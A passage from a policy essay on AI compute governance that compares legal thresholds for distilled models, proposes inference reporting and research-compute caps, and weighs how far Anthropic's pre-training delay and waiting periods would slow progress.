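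| RAISE Act, with California's definition instead | Training: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not covered |

The student is only 10% above the EU's threshold, so a slight underestimate of its compute could wrongly place it below. Its compute is also harder to estimate if another company ran the teacher, because the student's developer may not know how much compute that took.

Counting the compute used to generate training data does little to catch developers who copy rivals' models, because even MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude probably took less than 1% of 10²⁵ FLOP to generate. New York's distillation clause avoids this problem because it depends on which model was the teacher, not on how much text it generated.

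Ord also points out that the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market. A developer could keep the student for internal use and have it write training data for the next model. California does ask large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but only for models above its own threshold.

### Keeping thresholds and adding to them

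Training compute works well as a first filter because it is easy to check and excludes the great majority of models. As Heim and Koessler pointed out, it can also be known before training starts, whereas capability tests can't be run until the model exists.

Adding deployment inference to the same count would lose much of that simplicity. In his February paper, Ord objected that a threshold on the combined total would depend on how people used a model as well as on the model itself. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. He also considered a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained to benefit from long reasoning. Most leading models now fit that description, so the rule would lower the threshold for nearly everyone.

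#### Capability tests

A regulator could instead use the threshold to choose which models to examine closely, and use tests to find dangerous models below it. EU law allows this because the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. According to Ord, California's law doesn't allow this approach.

The tests must account for inference compute, because a model that fails a hacking task when it gives a short answer may pass if it can reason for an hour. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget users can set per call, and to test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

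A limit per call wouldn't be enough for agents, which can make hundreds of calls on one task. The tests would also have to cover the whole agent, including its tools. For downloadable models, a declared budget could only be advice, because users control their own chips. Caparelli Piochi accepts that these measures would not deal with distillation, and suggests that developers also disclose where a model's abilities came from. Such a record would identify the teacher in the example above.

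#### Rules for developers

Another approach is to regulate companies instead of individual models. If the same company made both the teacher and the student, a rule for that company could cover both, along with any unreleased models. Ord thinks the risk of secret progress strengthens the case for this.

Revenue is a poor way to choose the companies, however. Z.ai made $27 million in revenue in the first half of 2025, which would have put it far below California's $500 million line even though outsiders closely watched the models it was training. A threshold based on R&D compute would cover such a company. It would also count experiments and internal inference, which a threshold for a single model can miss.

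#### Reporting internal inference

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use their chips and let an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would report customer serving separately from internal inference, which includes rollouts, evaluations and coding agents, and would report how much of their customer serving later feeds into training. This would give regulators figures missing from today's company accounts, including how much R&D compute goes to running models.

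These measures would be useful even if inference contributed less to AI progress than some people argue, because the figures would help settle how much it contributes. The main drawbacks are the loss of confidentiality and the staff time required. Rivals could learn a good deal about a company's strategy from a detailed breakdown, so regulators might have to keep some of it private.

### Pauses that cover only training

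On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he opposed a general pause but argued that developers needed to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

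Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, estimated a much smaller effect on progress, with its model of AI development giving a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

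That estimate assumes that Anthropic's other R&D continues, and the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. Still, the low figure fits OpenAI's spending in 2024, when final training runs took less than a tenth of its R&D compute budget. A similar company could postpone a final run, keep more than nine-tenths of its R&D going, and use the idle chips for something else. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might use the time to post-train models it had already pre-trained.

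The decision can still be useful even though it delays capabilities only briefly. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model harder to steal, that added security will help no matter when dangerous capabilities arrive.

#### Waiting before using a new model for research

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei proposed that US law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Such a wait restricts internal inference, since the model is already trained and the company has the chips to run it.

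| Measure | AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying pre-training by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Other R&D continues |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | The company keeps to it as AI progress accelerates |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones | It starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model |
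| Capping capabilities work at 15% of compute | About a year to the point where AI rapidly speeds up its own development | It starts in January 2027 |

A 14-day wait can cause a delay of more than 14 days because it applies to each new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same AI Futures model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delay isn't longer because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures model, so their agreement adds little evidence that either is right.

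These estimates also depend on how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project expects AIs that do research to become very productive, so restricting their use has a large effect in its model. If chips for experiments are the tighter limit, as Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic suggests, waiting would achieve less and a cap on R&D compute would achieve more.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and research would continue throughout.

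#### Capping research compute

Under Larsen and Dean's cap, developers would move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, capabilities R&D initially uses 64% of the company's compute. The cap would cover experiments, data generation and internal inference as well as training runs, which helps explain why its estimated effect is much larger than that of a pre-training delay.

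But a cap on the share of compute allows more compute as the total grows. If the company's compute quadrupled in a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has been doing, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, and capabilities research would have almost as much compute as it started with. Serving more customers could speed this up by helping to pay for chips. A lasting limit would have to be a fixed amount of compute or a percentage that falls over time.

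OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Such a limit could catch an efficiently trained model that used few FLOP. But Pachocki acknowledged that it would miss advances outside pre-training, such as those from reinforcement learning, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They add that developers could game the limit, for example with a model that never used the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

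### Could inspectors tell training from inference?

Inspectors could probably recognise a large pre-training run by the heavy, regular traffic between thousands of chips, which serving customers doesn't require.

Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because the chips that generate rollouts do the same work as chips serving customers. They may also be in a different data centre from the chips that update the model, since the text they generate is easy to move. The 16 billion tokens in the earlier worked example would take up about 64 GB at four bytes per token, which fits on a memory stick. Inspectors could look for new parameters arriving after each update, since a company usually serves a released model unchanged for weeks. But Cursor's Tab model was also updated frequently while serving customers, and its live requests were also used as rollouts, so no measurement of the chips could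 have classed that work as only training or only serving.

Inspectors would therefore need to know what happened to the output. In Larsen and Dean's system, the company logs every job, including who ran it, which model and data it used and whether the results feed into training. Software and staff classify the jobs, and anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work even if it also helps safety. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely. A company might store customers' conversations and decide to train on them a year later. Auditors would therefore have to trace training data to its source as well as check each job when it ran.

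A rule about particular models would avoid some of this sorting. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a hash of each new model version with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the parameters. For a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. An inspector would look up when a running model's hash was filed, without having to work out the purpose of every job.

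Under the proposal, continuing to train a version doesn't count as using it, so a developer could keep generating rollouts and updating the model throughout the wait. annawang chose not to block further training partly because doing so would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The rule would therefore slow the use of models as researchers but not reinforcement learning.

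Checks between countries would be harder still. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. They make verification a key part of it because the two sides don't trust each other. Company logs would be weak evidence here, because a government that wanted to cheat could pressure both the company and its auditor.
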